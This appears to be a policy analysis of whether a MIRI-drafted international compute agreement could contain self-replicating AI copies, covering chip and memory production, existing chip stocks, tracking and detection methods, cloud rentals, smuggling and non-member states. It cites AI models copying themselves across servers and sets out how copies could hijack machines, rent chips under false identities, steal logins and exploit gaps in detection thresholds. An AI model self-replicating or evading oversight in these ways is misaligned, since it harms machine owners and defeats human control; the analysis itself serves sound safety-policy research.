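Production is likely to grow, though perhaps not quickly. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei now expects its Ascend 960DT early in 2027, three quarters ahead of plan. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) reports that SMIC had record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion and that its fabs were almost full. SMIC's co-chief executive expects a severe industry-wide capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028.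 To make many more AI chips, SMIC would therefore need more equipment or would have to turn other customers away.

HBM is a tighter bottleneck for China than processors are. The three foreign firms account for all the revenue in Counterpoint's HBM ranking. CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary computer memory (DRAM), had 9 per cent of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). HBM is made of stacked DRAM, so CXMT has a good starting point for producing it. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that a second Beijing factory should raise CXMT's capacity to about 600,000 wafers a month, close to Samsung's 650,000 to 700,000. A Counterpoint analyst quoted there says the main question is how much of the money from CXMT's stock-market listing will go into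 HBM and other advanced memory.

China's EUV effort is much further from production. In autumn 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source that it said produced just over 15 watts. A commercial machine needs roughly 500 watts, according to the Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. ASML was already using 250 watts in volume production in 2018, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*, and its machines rely on more than 800 suppliers.

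A separate state-backed team, which includes former ASML engineers, reportedly finished a complete prototype machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. It produces EUV light but hasn't made a working chip. According to the Tribune, the government's target for chip production is 2028, but people familiar with the project consider 2030 more realistic. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubt that China can develop a viable machine within ten years. The two forecasts may concern different achievements, since making a few working chips is much easier than producing a steady supply at a competitive price, and a government could run a machine that isn't commercially viable.

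China's progress with DUV probably matters more for replication. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun producing its own immersion machines for limited commercial use. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, is cautious about such news because China announced a DUV machine several years ago and he has yet to hear of its use in mass production. Still, Soha cites a forecast by Bernstein Research that Chinese suppliers' share of China's market for wafer-making equipment will rise from 28 per cent in 2026 to 52 per cent in 2028.

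Refusing to sell chipmaking equipment puts less pressure on a country that makes its own. The MIRI draft relies on China being a founding member, so inspectors would work inside the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and CXMT. If China stayed out, the same factories could produce chips for AI copies to run on outside the agreement's reach.

### Older processes and ordinary memory

Chips that host AI models well can be made without EUV lithography, the strongest bottleneck in the supply chain. Nvidia's A100, on which Palisade Research's 27-billion-parameter model copied itself, was made with a 7-nanometre process that did not use EUV. Several older Nvidia cards also have enough memory to hold that model at 4 bits. The last column shows the maximum speed at which each card could run the model, given its memory bandwidth.

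| Processor | Year | Process | EUV used? | Memory | Highest speed, tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla M40 | 2016 | 28 nm | No | 24 GB | 21 |
| Tesla P40 | 2016 | 16 nm | No | 24 GB | 26 |
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 8 nm | No | 24 GB | 69 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | No | 80 GB | 151 |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 5 nm class | Yes | 24 GB | 75 |

An agent would run more slowly on the two oldest cards than this suggests, because it has to process a lot of text before it writes anything and those cards do arithmetic slowly. It would still run far faster than on the Android TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment. So a factory that can print 28-nanometre circuits can make a usable host for a mid-sized model, given a good design and enough memory.

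Some AI chips made on older processes would be poor hosts for a self-replicating AI. PauseAI suggests that Groq's AI chip, which was built on a 14-nanometre process, could point to a gap in chip controls. But that chip has only about 230 MB of memory, so a 27-billion-parameter model at 8 bits would need more than 100 of them.

The memory in most of these cards is also easier to get than HBM. Of the five, only the A100 uses HBM. Gaming cards use graphics memory, while the Mac Studio uses a type of DRAM first developed for phones. Ma reports that CXMT has begun mass-producing new chips of this type, each holding 24 gigabits, so eight would provide 24 GB.

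Production of ordinary memory is still fairly concentrated. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron took 87 per cent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). CXMT had most of the rest, and three Taiwanese firms, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, shared about 3 per cent. The three largest firms also make nearly all graphics memory, so inspectors could follow it into gaming cards much as they would follow HBM. Inspectors could also record how much DRAM a factory sells, but DRAM goes into almost every computer, phone and car, and very little of it would go to hosts for runaway AI systems.

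### How many more factories

Extending the limits from frontier AI chips to any chip able to host a mid-sized model would cover more processor and memory factories. The estimates below are rough. They count each factory campus once, even if it contains several fabs, and rely on chipmakers' public information about their sites. The first row includes Samsung, Intel and SMIC plants that could take over from TSMC, so it covers more plants than those that now make frontier AI chips.

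| Hardware that inspectors have to cover | Processor sites | Memory sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI chips and their HBM | 8 to 12 | 6 to 8 | 14 to 20 |
| Processors at 16 nm or finer, and all DRAM | 25 to 35 | 20 to 25 | 45 to 60 |
| Processors at 28 nm or finer, and all DRAM | 50 to 70 | 20 to 25 | 70 to 95 |

Covering processes down to the 16-nanometre class would mean some 30 to 40 more sites, about three times the original number. Including 28 nanometres would add another 25 to 35. Inspecting packaging as well would multiply the work, because ordinary packaging takes place at several hundred plants. Inspectors could avoid visiting most of these plants by counting dies at the fab and again when the finished products go on sale, but they would lose the chance to catch a diversion between the two counts.

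An international body could inspect this many factories. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Fabs are also large, expensive and hard to move.

Inspectors would have to do a different kind of work. A plant that packages frontier AI chips makes a small number of valuable products, mostly for large companies with data centres. A 28-nanometre fab makes chips for washing machines, cars and routers, and perhaps one order in a thousand is for something that could run a language model. China alone produced 53 billion chips in July 2026, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). Nearly all of them were far too simple to host an AI system, but inspectors would have to identify the exceptions.

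A production cap would be harder still. Limiting frontier AI chips would mainly affect a few dozen large buyers, but limiting every processor and memory chip that might end up in a host would mean rationing computers and phones when memory is already scarce. IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) gives an average DRAM price of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, or about $365 for 24 GB. It also reports that the main new memory fabs won't start production until 2028.

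The shortage shows that restricting only the best chips could increase the supply of others. HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same kinds of wafers, and TSMC can make gaming processors on lines that now make AI processors. If an agreement stopped production of HBM and AI processors, manufacturers would have a strong incentive to use the free capacity for products they could still sell. There would be far fewer H100s and probably more gaming cards and desktops with large memories. This would greatly hinder frontier training but might not hinder a replicating model with 27 billion parameters at all.

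Negotiators could reduce this effect by limiting the memory on each new gaming card to 12 GB, slightly below the 13.5 GB such a model needs at 4 bits. Nvidia and AMD design most of these cards, so the rule would be fairly easy to apply at the factory. It would annoy people who edit video or run models at home, and an owner could get around it by putting two cards in one computer. But it would still make a typical new gaming computer a worse host, without requiring home inspections.

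## Chips already sold, installed or rented out

The fourth premise is that authorities can find and control existing chips. A 12 GB limit on new gaming cards would not affect the 24 GB cards already in people's computers, and even closing every fab would not stop the AI chips already working. Authorities can probably control the chips in the large data centres that hold most of the world's AI computing power. Finding and controlling single chips and small clusters is much harder, and a mid-sized copy needs no more than these to run.

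### How much there is and who owns it

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined speed of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running by then. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the combined speed of all chips ever sold rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Sales up to mid-2025 came to roughly 12 million H100-equivalents, so the total a year later was about 31 million.

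That figure could be far off, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only the largest designers and its high estimate for a given chip is typically about twice its low estimate. Many newer chips are faster than an H100, so 31 million H100-equivalents means fewer than 31 million chips.

Capacity for running agents has grown faster than raw speed. Li's 4.6-fold increase comes from an index of how many requests a chip could serve at once if each came from an agent with a long text history. One Nvidia GB300 equals eight H200s on this index, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Li's work. The index is theoretical, and a test with the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached only about half the predicted output on a GB300. It is still a better guide than H100-equivalents to how many agents the world's chips could run, which is what matters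 here.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 to five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. An agreement that bound the five American companies would therefore reach most of the world's AI computing within days.

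It is easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could identify which companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which relies on permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15 per cent of the total. Governments could ask the known owners where the rest of their chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much of the 4.5 million whose owners Epoch AI could not identify, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

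That million is an upper bound on the largest secret training cluster anyone could build. It could also be a million separate hosts for replication, since one H100 is enough to run a 27-billion-parameter copy. Even if inspectors controlled 99 per cent of 31 million H100-equivalents, the other 310,000 could run at least 310,000 such copies.

### Gaming cards and other consumer machines

Nobody publishes a count of the consumer machines that could host a copy of a self-replicating AI, so any figure is rough. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, had about 132 million monthly users in 2021. In its recent hardware surveys, 2 to 3 per cent of machines had a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory. That suggests Steam's users have three or four million such cards. Offices, laboratories and former cryptocurrency miners own others.

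Even if all of those gaming cards were as fast as an RTX 4090, they would equal only 1.0 to 1.3 million H100s, or about 4 per cent of the computing capacity of AI chips. But they add a great many hosts, each in a different building.

Macs may add more. Apple has sold more than 100 million of them since it began making its own processors in 2020, and if one in ten has at least 32 GB of shared memory, ten million could hold a 27-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter, though most would run it slowly. About a third of the computers in Steam's surveys have 32 GB of ordinary memory, enough for a mixture-of-experts model such as Gemma.

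### What a production freeze would leave

If fabs stopped making AI chips, the existing stock would shrink only as chips broke or their owners scrapped them. With a constant failure rate, the share still working is:

share left = (1 − yearly failure rate)^years

At 9 per cent a year, 0.91⁵ = 0.62, so 62 per cent of the chips would still run after five years.

| Chips failing each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
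|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% |
| 9% | 62% | 39% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |

Some evidence for a yearly failure rate near 9 per cent comes from Meta, which logged 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from the GPUs' memory in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024. That rate assumes every interruption meant a dead chip. Engineers can clear many such faults with a restart or a repair, so the true loss was probably lower. Owners who couldn't buy replacements would also have good reason to run their chips more gently and to salvage parts from broken ones. Scher and colleagues would forbid unauthorised salvage, and under their draft agreement, a broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

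Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, and how long AI chips last in normal use is disputed. This makes little difference so far, because chips sold in the last two years make up the large majority of the stock.

A freeze on chip production would limit computing power far more by preventing growth than by leaving failed chips unreplaced. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, use Epoch AI's figures to project about 200 million "chips" by the end of 2028, which presumably means H100-equivalents. If production had stopped in mid-2026 and 9 per cent of chips failed each year, about 24 million would remain at the end of 2028, seven-eighths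 fewer than projected.

Chip failures at 9 per cent a year would take ten years to undo the 2.6-fold rise in raw speed between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and sixteen years to undo the 4.6-fold rise in capacity for agents. So a freeze helps mainly against a replicator that would otherwise outgrow today's hardware. For a decade, it would hardly affect one that needs only a few thousand machines.

### Registers, records and monitored buildings

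Chips already sold are harder to track than new ones, as Barnett argues, partly because they may have passed through resellers and smugglers who left no records. A state might also stockpile chips if it expected an agreement, or refuse to let inspectors into its military data centres. Even an honest government would have trouble proving to a rival that it had no hidden chips.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They are replying to people who would leave old chips alone because new production will soon far outnumber them. Their argument is about large training runs, but it is at least as strong for replication.

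The draft agreement would first require each state to register, within 120 days, every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The appendix gives a different timetable, which allows one day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten days for those above 1,000, and a hundred days for those above 100. It allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100, and its entry for a single H100-equivalent is "Never".

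Sales records let officials check whether owners have registered all their chips, though they can't reveal chips resold for cash. Officials can check the largest buyers quickly, because four or five customers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. Checking the other half takes longer because Nvidia often sells to server assemblers such as Dell and Supermicro. Nvidia's records may stop there, so investigators would need the assemblers' records to find the final buyer. Scher and colleagues rate this method as very useful to domestic authorities down to about 1,000 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful down to 16.

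Registered chips would then move into monitored facilities. Data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are and admit inspectors. Clusters below 1,000 would go by lorry to a larger site, where their owners would keep ownership and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues suggest, though, that the US government might have to use its power to seize property for public purposes, which requires compensation. The draft doesn't mention that the move would also make it harder for a self-replicating AI system to break into the chips, since a university's twenty H100s may sit behind weak passwords while the larger site would be professionally guarded.

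A buy-back could recover chips from owners who are willing to sell. Scher and colleagues consider compensation most useful for holdings of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, and they would also pay for broken chips so that nobody repairs them. At $30,000 each, a million H100s would cost $30 billion, about 3 per cent of the industry's current annual spending on AI chips and data centres. Four million gaming cards at $2,000 each would cost $8 billion. Some owners would refuse to sell, and others might use the money to buy a newer card, so a buy-back of gaming cards would make sense only alongside a memory limit on new cards.

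These voluntary methods may work better against replication than against secret training. Whoever runs a forbidden training project will hide the chips, but the owner of a hijacked server is a victim with every reason to want the intruder gone. If a register included small holdings, authorities could use it to warn owners when a replicating system appeared, and many would cooperate. It wouldn't help with owners who had started a copy of the system on purpose.

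### Searching for hidden chips

Inspectors need other methods to find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what data centres of three sizes look like from outside, and the distinguishing signs disappear as the data centres get smaller.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. The site needs an array of cooling towers or large chillers, but the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. That much cooling on such a small building looks unusual in a satellite image, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units, of a kind found on 43 per cent of American commercial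 buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which automatic detection from satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and they caution that intelligence agencies may do better than published research.

Electricity records have the same weakness. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, although aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much. A steady 100 kilowatts, enough for a hundred H100-equivalents, is common among the millions of mid-sized business customers in the United States. A single H100 draws 700 watts, less than an electric kettle. A determined owner could also generate power on site and leave no record with the electricity company.

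These results apply when nobody is trying to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if they were deliberately concealed. They add that if the tracking of new chips works, authorities would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts, because no new chips would reach hidden sites afterwards.

Once inside a building, inspectors can easily recognise data centres of most sizes. But they can't visit every building, so they need leads from whistleblowers, technicians or electricity bills. Scher and colleagues also propose that police pose as buyers and sellers on the black market. They expect these sting operations to be most useful for finding data centres with 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, which satellites can't detect.

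### Location checks

Much of this searching would be unnecessary if chips could be located remotely. In one common design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a built-in secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow the area, often to a single country but not to a single building.

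Barnett wants the check to be always on, so that a chip stops working if it can't prove where it is, because an owner could switch off an optional check. Today's chips don't have a mandatory one. Scher and colleagues say a firmware update, which changes the software built into the chip, could add location tracking to some of them, but owners could decline the update and a capable state could probably defeat the tracking. Drawing on earlier research, they expect mechanisms that could withstand covert tampering by states to take two to five years to develop. They hope to retrofit older chips in one or two years, but only if authorities are already tracking them, so retrofitting can't find missing chips.

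This is the only method that could in principle work for each individual chip. It would also catch a chip that left its registered site. But it would miss an AI copy that broke into a properly registered chip, because the chip would still be at its registered site.

The table gives the approximate size, in H100-equivalents, of the chip holdings that each method can find. It combines the ratings of Scher and colleagues with the physical analysis of Koopmanschap and Barten.

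| Method | Smallest holding it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and heat | 10,000; sometimes 1,000 | Small, underground or disguised sites |
| Electricity records | 10,000 | Sites that generate their own power |
| Sales records | 1,000; sometimes 16 | Resold and smuggled chips |
| Inspection | 100; sometimes 16 | Buildings that nobody suspects |
| Registration and consolidation | 16, under the MIRI draft | Owners who don't declare |
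| Buy-back | 16, or one chip if the offer extends that far | Owners who won't sell |
| Built-in location check | 1 | Older chips and broken safeguards |

Lowering the register's limit to a single H100 would therefore be easier than enforcing it, because officials would have few ways to find chips that owners didn't declare. Consumer cards are even harder to track. Barnett thinks that if a model were dangerous merely to run, monitoring even the small clusters able to run it might be prohibitively difficult.

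### Smuggled chips

American export controls have not stopped smugglers from bringing large numbers of AI chips into China. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers brought in over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s in 2024. Press reports suggest that the trade continued through 2025, with shipments worth several billion dollars, or at least tens of thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues put the number of H100s already smuggled into China at between 100,000 and one million.

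China's known holdings at the end of 2025 were about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so smuggled chips could add about 10% to 90% to that total. This wide range is evidence about premise four, because well-informed researchers can't estimate the number of smuggled chips to within a factor of ten.

Each of 100,000 untracked H100s is a possible host for a self-replicating AI, and their buyers have a strong interest in keeping them off any list. Epoch AI points out that smuggling doesn't come close to closing the gap between Chinese companies and the American giants, but that comparison may suit a race to train the best model better than it suits replication.

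The record might be better under a treaty, because American officials have been trying to keep chips out of China while its government wanted to let them in. If China joined, its police could question the resellers and repair shops that handle smuggled chips, and it could offer an amnesty to owners who registered them. This would help to find chips in China, but smugglers could take chips to countries outside the agreement instead.

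### Rented chips

The company that owns a chip is often not the one using it. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and it rented nearly all of them from cloud companies, which run data centres for other firms. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists rented chips under their owner. Even a complete and accurate treaty register would not show who was running what on the chips if it listed them the same way.

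Cloud companies also rent out single chips by the hour. A replicating system that opened an account under a false identity could run ordinary inference on a registered chip in an inspected building. Methods for finding hidden chips would not help, because inspectors would already know about the chip.

Cloud companies could be required to verify who their customers are, as banks must under "know your customer" rules. They would check an identity document or a company registration, find out who ultimately controls any corporate customer, and record how each customer pays. They would then watch for changes, such as a small design studio suddenly renting fifty GPUs.

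Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only two include identity checks by computing providers. The MIRI draft doesn't include them, perhaps because someone renting a few chips can't train anything dangerous.

National laws also have gaps. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities, including their names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. It had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. The department's 2026 rule on remote access applies only at roughly 758 H100s or more, far more than a copy of an AI needs. China has required real names for many online services since 2017, and its cloud companies check their customers' identities, but China's rules don't bind providers elsewhere.

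To work against self-replication, a rule on renting chips would have to apply to every rental, with no minimum number of chips or hours. It would also have to cover resellers and the small online marketplaces where people rent out their own gaming cards. Otherwise an AI system that a large provider turned away could go to a less careful one the same day. Cloud companies would object that such checks delay honest customers, many of whom want a GPU for only an afternoon.

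Even a strict check shows only who opened the account. An AI system could pay someone to open one or set up a company with a real director. It could also steal the login of a customer who passed the check years ago. That customer would get the bill and might notice within days, but a large company whose spending on computing is already erratic might not notice for a month.

Identity checks don't help when the customer is genuine and the problem is its own software. If an AI company's agent started an extra copy of itself on chips the company already rented, the cloud provider would see what looked like the customer's usual work. Only the AI company could detect the copy, by keeping a list of the models it means to run and comparing it with what is running.

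Rented chips give the authorities a large advantage, because once someone identifies a copy, the provider can shut it down in seconds and look for other accounts that used the same payment details. The copy also has to keep paying rent. GPU rental prices rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026 because supply was tight, and a production freeze would probably push them up further. If rents doubled, a copy that now pays $24 to $48 a day would have to pay $48 to $96, though a copy on a hijacked machine would still pay nothing.

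Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips to steer them towards the cloud. This would keep more of the hardware in large buildings that inspectors can find. However, anyone in the world with an account could then use those chips, so identity checks would also be needed.

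## Why nearly every country would have to take part

The fifth premise is that enough states take part, and how many is enough depends on what the agreement is meant to limit. Only a few states make high-end AI chips and the tools to produce them, so a small group could cut the supply of new chips without anyone else's consent. But a copy of an AI system can run in any country with a data centre or a good gaming computer, and usually only that country's authorities can order someone to switch it off.

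Researchers at Oxford University found AI data centres in only about 32 countries in 2025. If AI copies needed data-centre hardware, about thirty governments could control nearly all the machines able to run them. But a 27-billion-parameter model can probably run on a gaming graphics card, which shops sell almost everywhere. Controlling all the machines able to run such a model would therefore require most of the 193 United Nations member states to take part.

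### What each producer could block

Six governments each have authority over something that makers of high-end AI chips can't yet get enough of elsewhere. China, by contrast, matters mainly for what those six can't stop it from making.

| Producer | What its firms supply | What it could block alone |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's EUV machines | New EUV fabs at once, and existing ones gradually as parts and service ran out |
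| Germany | Zeiss's mirrors for those machines | New EUV machines |
| Taiwan | TSMC's processors and packaging | Most new high-end AI chips, within weeks or months |
| South Korea | Memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, with 83% of HBM revenue | Most new high-end AI chips, once buyers had used up their stockpiles |
| Japan | Photoresist, silicon wafers and wafer-coating machines | Most advanced chips of every kind |
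| United States | Chip designs, design software and chipmaking tools | New designs, and much foreign production that relies on American tools |
| China | Its own processors and memory, and some raw materials | Its own output, and some materials for everyone else |

US export rules extend further abroad than any other country's. Since 2020, some of them have applied to foreign chips made with American tools or software, which is how the United States stopped TSMC from filling Huawei's orders.

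South Korea may have the most influence over China's AI chip production. Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* reported in September 2025 that Huawei was relying on a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mainly from Samsung. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected China's own memory maker, CXMT, to produce enough HBM in 2026 for at most 300,000 of Huawei's 910C processors. If China had to rely on CXMT's memory, its chip production would slow but not stop, and only China's own participation could restrict it further.

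An agreement led by the United States and China would need inspectors in TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. This is a diplomatic problem because Taiwan isn't a member of the United Nations and China claims it as Chinese territory. But the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants without recognising Taiwan as a state, under a 1971 agreement that also includes the United States.

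### The argument from one outsider

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to superintelligence has to extend to all countries. If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues write, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Applied to self-replication, the argument has three steps:

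1. A state outside the agreement can buy, build or shelter computing capacity.
2. Copies of an AI system cross borders at almost no cost, so they can use capacity in any country.
3. The more the members restrain themselves, the more a state gains by staying outside.

In the first step, an outsider is least likely to build its own chips, because it would need its own fabs. Buying them is easier. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the United States began in November 2026 to require licences for shipping advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese companies were using data centres abroad. None of these countries is an American adversary, but customers elsewhere can use the chips on their territory. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, presumably because they are subject to American law wherever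 they build. An agreement could use the same method to control some hosts in countries that hadn't joined.

Sheltering copies takes the least effort, since a country outside the agreement only has to leave its existing machines alone. Suppose it holds a thousandth of the world's AI computing, or about 31,000 H100-equivalents. Based on William Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, training a frontier model on that many chips would take at least 13 to 19 months, which would give foreign intelligence services time to notice. The same chips could start running 31,000 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model, or 3,100 copies of GLM-5.2, on the first day.

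The second step is nearly correct. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits take about two minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and in Palisade's test a model copied itself through four countries. But moving is easy only if there is somewhere to move to. A country outside the agreement can run only as many copies as its chips allow, and any other copies need hosts in member states, where the authorities can look for them.

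A safe country would still let copies return after every clean-up. The number in member states would settle at roughly:

copies in member states = successful break-ins per day × days until removal

If 1,000 sheltered copies each broke into one machine a day, and owners took the median of ten days to detect an intruder and removed it at once, about 10,000 copies would be running in member states at any time. If owners removed them within a day, there would be about 1,000. This assumes that the new copies don't spread further, which would raise both numbers. Faster removal could therefore do as much good as persuading another country to join. Similarly, a country that signed the agreement but couldn't police its networks would be almost as useful to the copies as one that had refused.

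The third step is much stronger for training than for replication. An outsider that trains a better model while others hold back can sell it or use it militarily, and leaders who don't believe the warnings may hope to control a superintelligence. In a post about countries outside its proposed agreement, MIRI adds that less careful firms there could undercut firms that pay for compliance. The compliant firms would then lobby their own governments not to join. Researchers might also move abroad, and even a few could greatly help a foreign project.

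A government gains little by sheltering runaway copies. It could charge more to rent out chips if they were scarcer, but lawful customers would pay the higher rents too, and they wouldn't break into neighbouring countries' computers. Neglect is the greater danger, because a poor country may need its few computer-security specialists for other work. MIRI expects the cost of monitoring to discourage small countries from joining the agreement, especially at the start, when few members share that cost.

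An outsider can also weaken an agreement by giving its members a reason to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes an agreement that includes China and all NATO members but leaves out some states with a modest ability to develop AI. In its example, one of those states obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice, in time to stay ahead of the outsider. A group of AI copies on a few hundred foreign servers probably wouldn't prompt anyone to withdraw, since leaving wouldn't remove them.

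### Starving outsiders of chips

MIRI thinks the agreement could start without every country. It argues that many of the dangers from outsiders would disappear if they had no AI chips. If China, the United States and their close allies all joined, no other country could realistically produce the best AI hardware. The members could stop selling it to outsiders and wait for the chips those countries already have to break or become obsolete.

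Cutting off new chips to countries outside the agreement would work well against frontier training. Those countries would fall further behind what a training run requires, and they couldn't secretly rent members' chips for one if inspectors were checking how the chips were used. The cutoff would also slow growth in the number of computers outside the agreement that are well suited to running AI copies, which may be its main value against self-replication.

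It wouldn't do much about the existing hosts. At the 9 per cent yearly failure rate used in the last section, an outsider with 31,000 H100s would still have about 19,000 working after five years. MIRI expects that running high-end models commercially on old or scarce chips would be too expensive for outsiders. That matters to a company selling AI services, but a copy on a hijacked server doesn't pay for the hardware or the electricity.

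An embargo could extend beyond AI chips. The MIRI draft's controls on advanced non-AI chips would apply to anything made on a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the processors in gaming computers, ordinary laptops, phones and many hospital machines. Refusing to sell any of these to countries outside the agreement would eventually reduce the number of hosts, but it would seriously harm people who had no say in whether their government joined. An embargo on only AI chips and large gaming cards would be easier to defend, though gaming cards would be easier to smuggle than data-centre servers.

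### How the MIRI draft treats outsiders

The draft relies first on incentives to bring in the remaining countries. Members would get access to shared computing clusters for approved uses, and richer members would share expertise with poorer ones and help them pay for monitoring. Scher and colleagues also mention security as a benefit. They expect nearly all states to follow if the United States and China lead, because of those two countries' influence and their lead in AI. MIRI adds that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on one or both of them for trade and technology.

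A country that still refused would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Article I would allow only members to own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services from non-members and restricting their access to the raw materials for chips. People and companies from member states could not fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere.

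Under Article XII, members would normally respond to a state or group trying to build superintelligence first with sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed or time was too short, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them in a targeted military attack. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. It could not use the attack to annex territory or replace a government. The executive council would review each case, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

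These powers would be much less useful against self-replication. Article XII applies when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence. A country with hijacked servers may not be trying to do anything with AI, and copying an existing model requires no training. Negotiators would have to add a separate trigger, perhaps a government's refusal to shut down copies after receiving their addresses.

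Bombing would also be a poor remedy, because destroying a building with a few copies of an AI in it would leave all the others running, and new ones could start elsewhere within the hour. Bombing would work better against a secret training project, which may depend on one large building whose loss could set it back by years.

Cyber operations are more promising. In 2019 French police took over the server that controlled Retadup, a computer worm, and used it to make infected machines delete the worm. Working with the security firm Avast, they cleaned more than 850,000 computers, many of them in Latin America. The operation worked because every infected machine got its instructions from a central server. An AI copy that carries its own weights and makes its own decisions may not have such a server. If it doesn't, police would have to get into each host separately or ask its owner for help.

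### Legitimacy, escalation and loss of power

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that hasn't accepted it. Members could agree not to punish one another for attacking an outsider, but that wouldn't make the attack lawful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that the speed of the threat may justify acting first. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack that has occurred. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a future threat.

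Scher and colleagues reply that states will act against serious threats whether or not a treaty allows it. They want the rules written down so that governments know what would provoke an attack and what would end it. That may well make miscalculation less likely, but a country outside the treaty would still have no say in the rules.

Most members would have little say either. The executive council would begin with only the United States and China, which could amend the agreement for everyone by consensus. Other states could recommend changes, which the council could ignore. Short-notice inspections would also need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the draft, both countries would run independent intelligence efforts to compensate for this.

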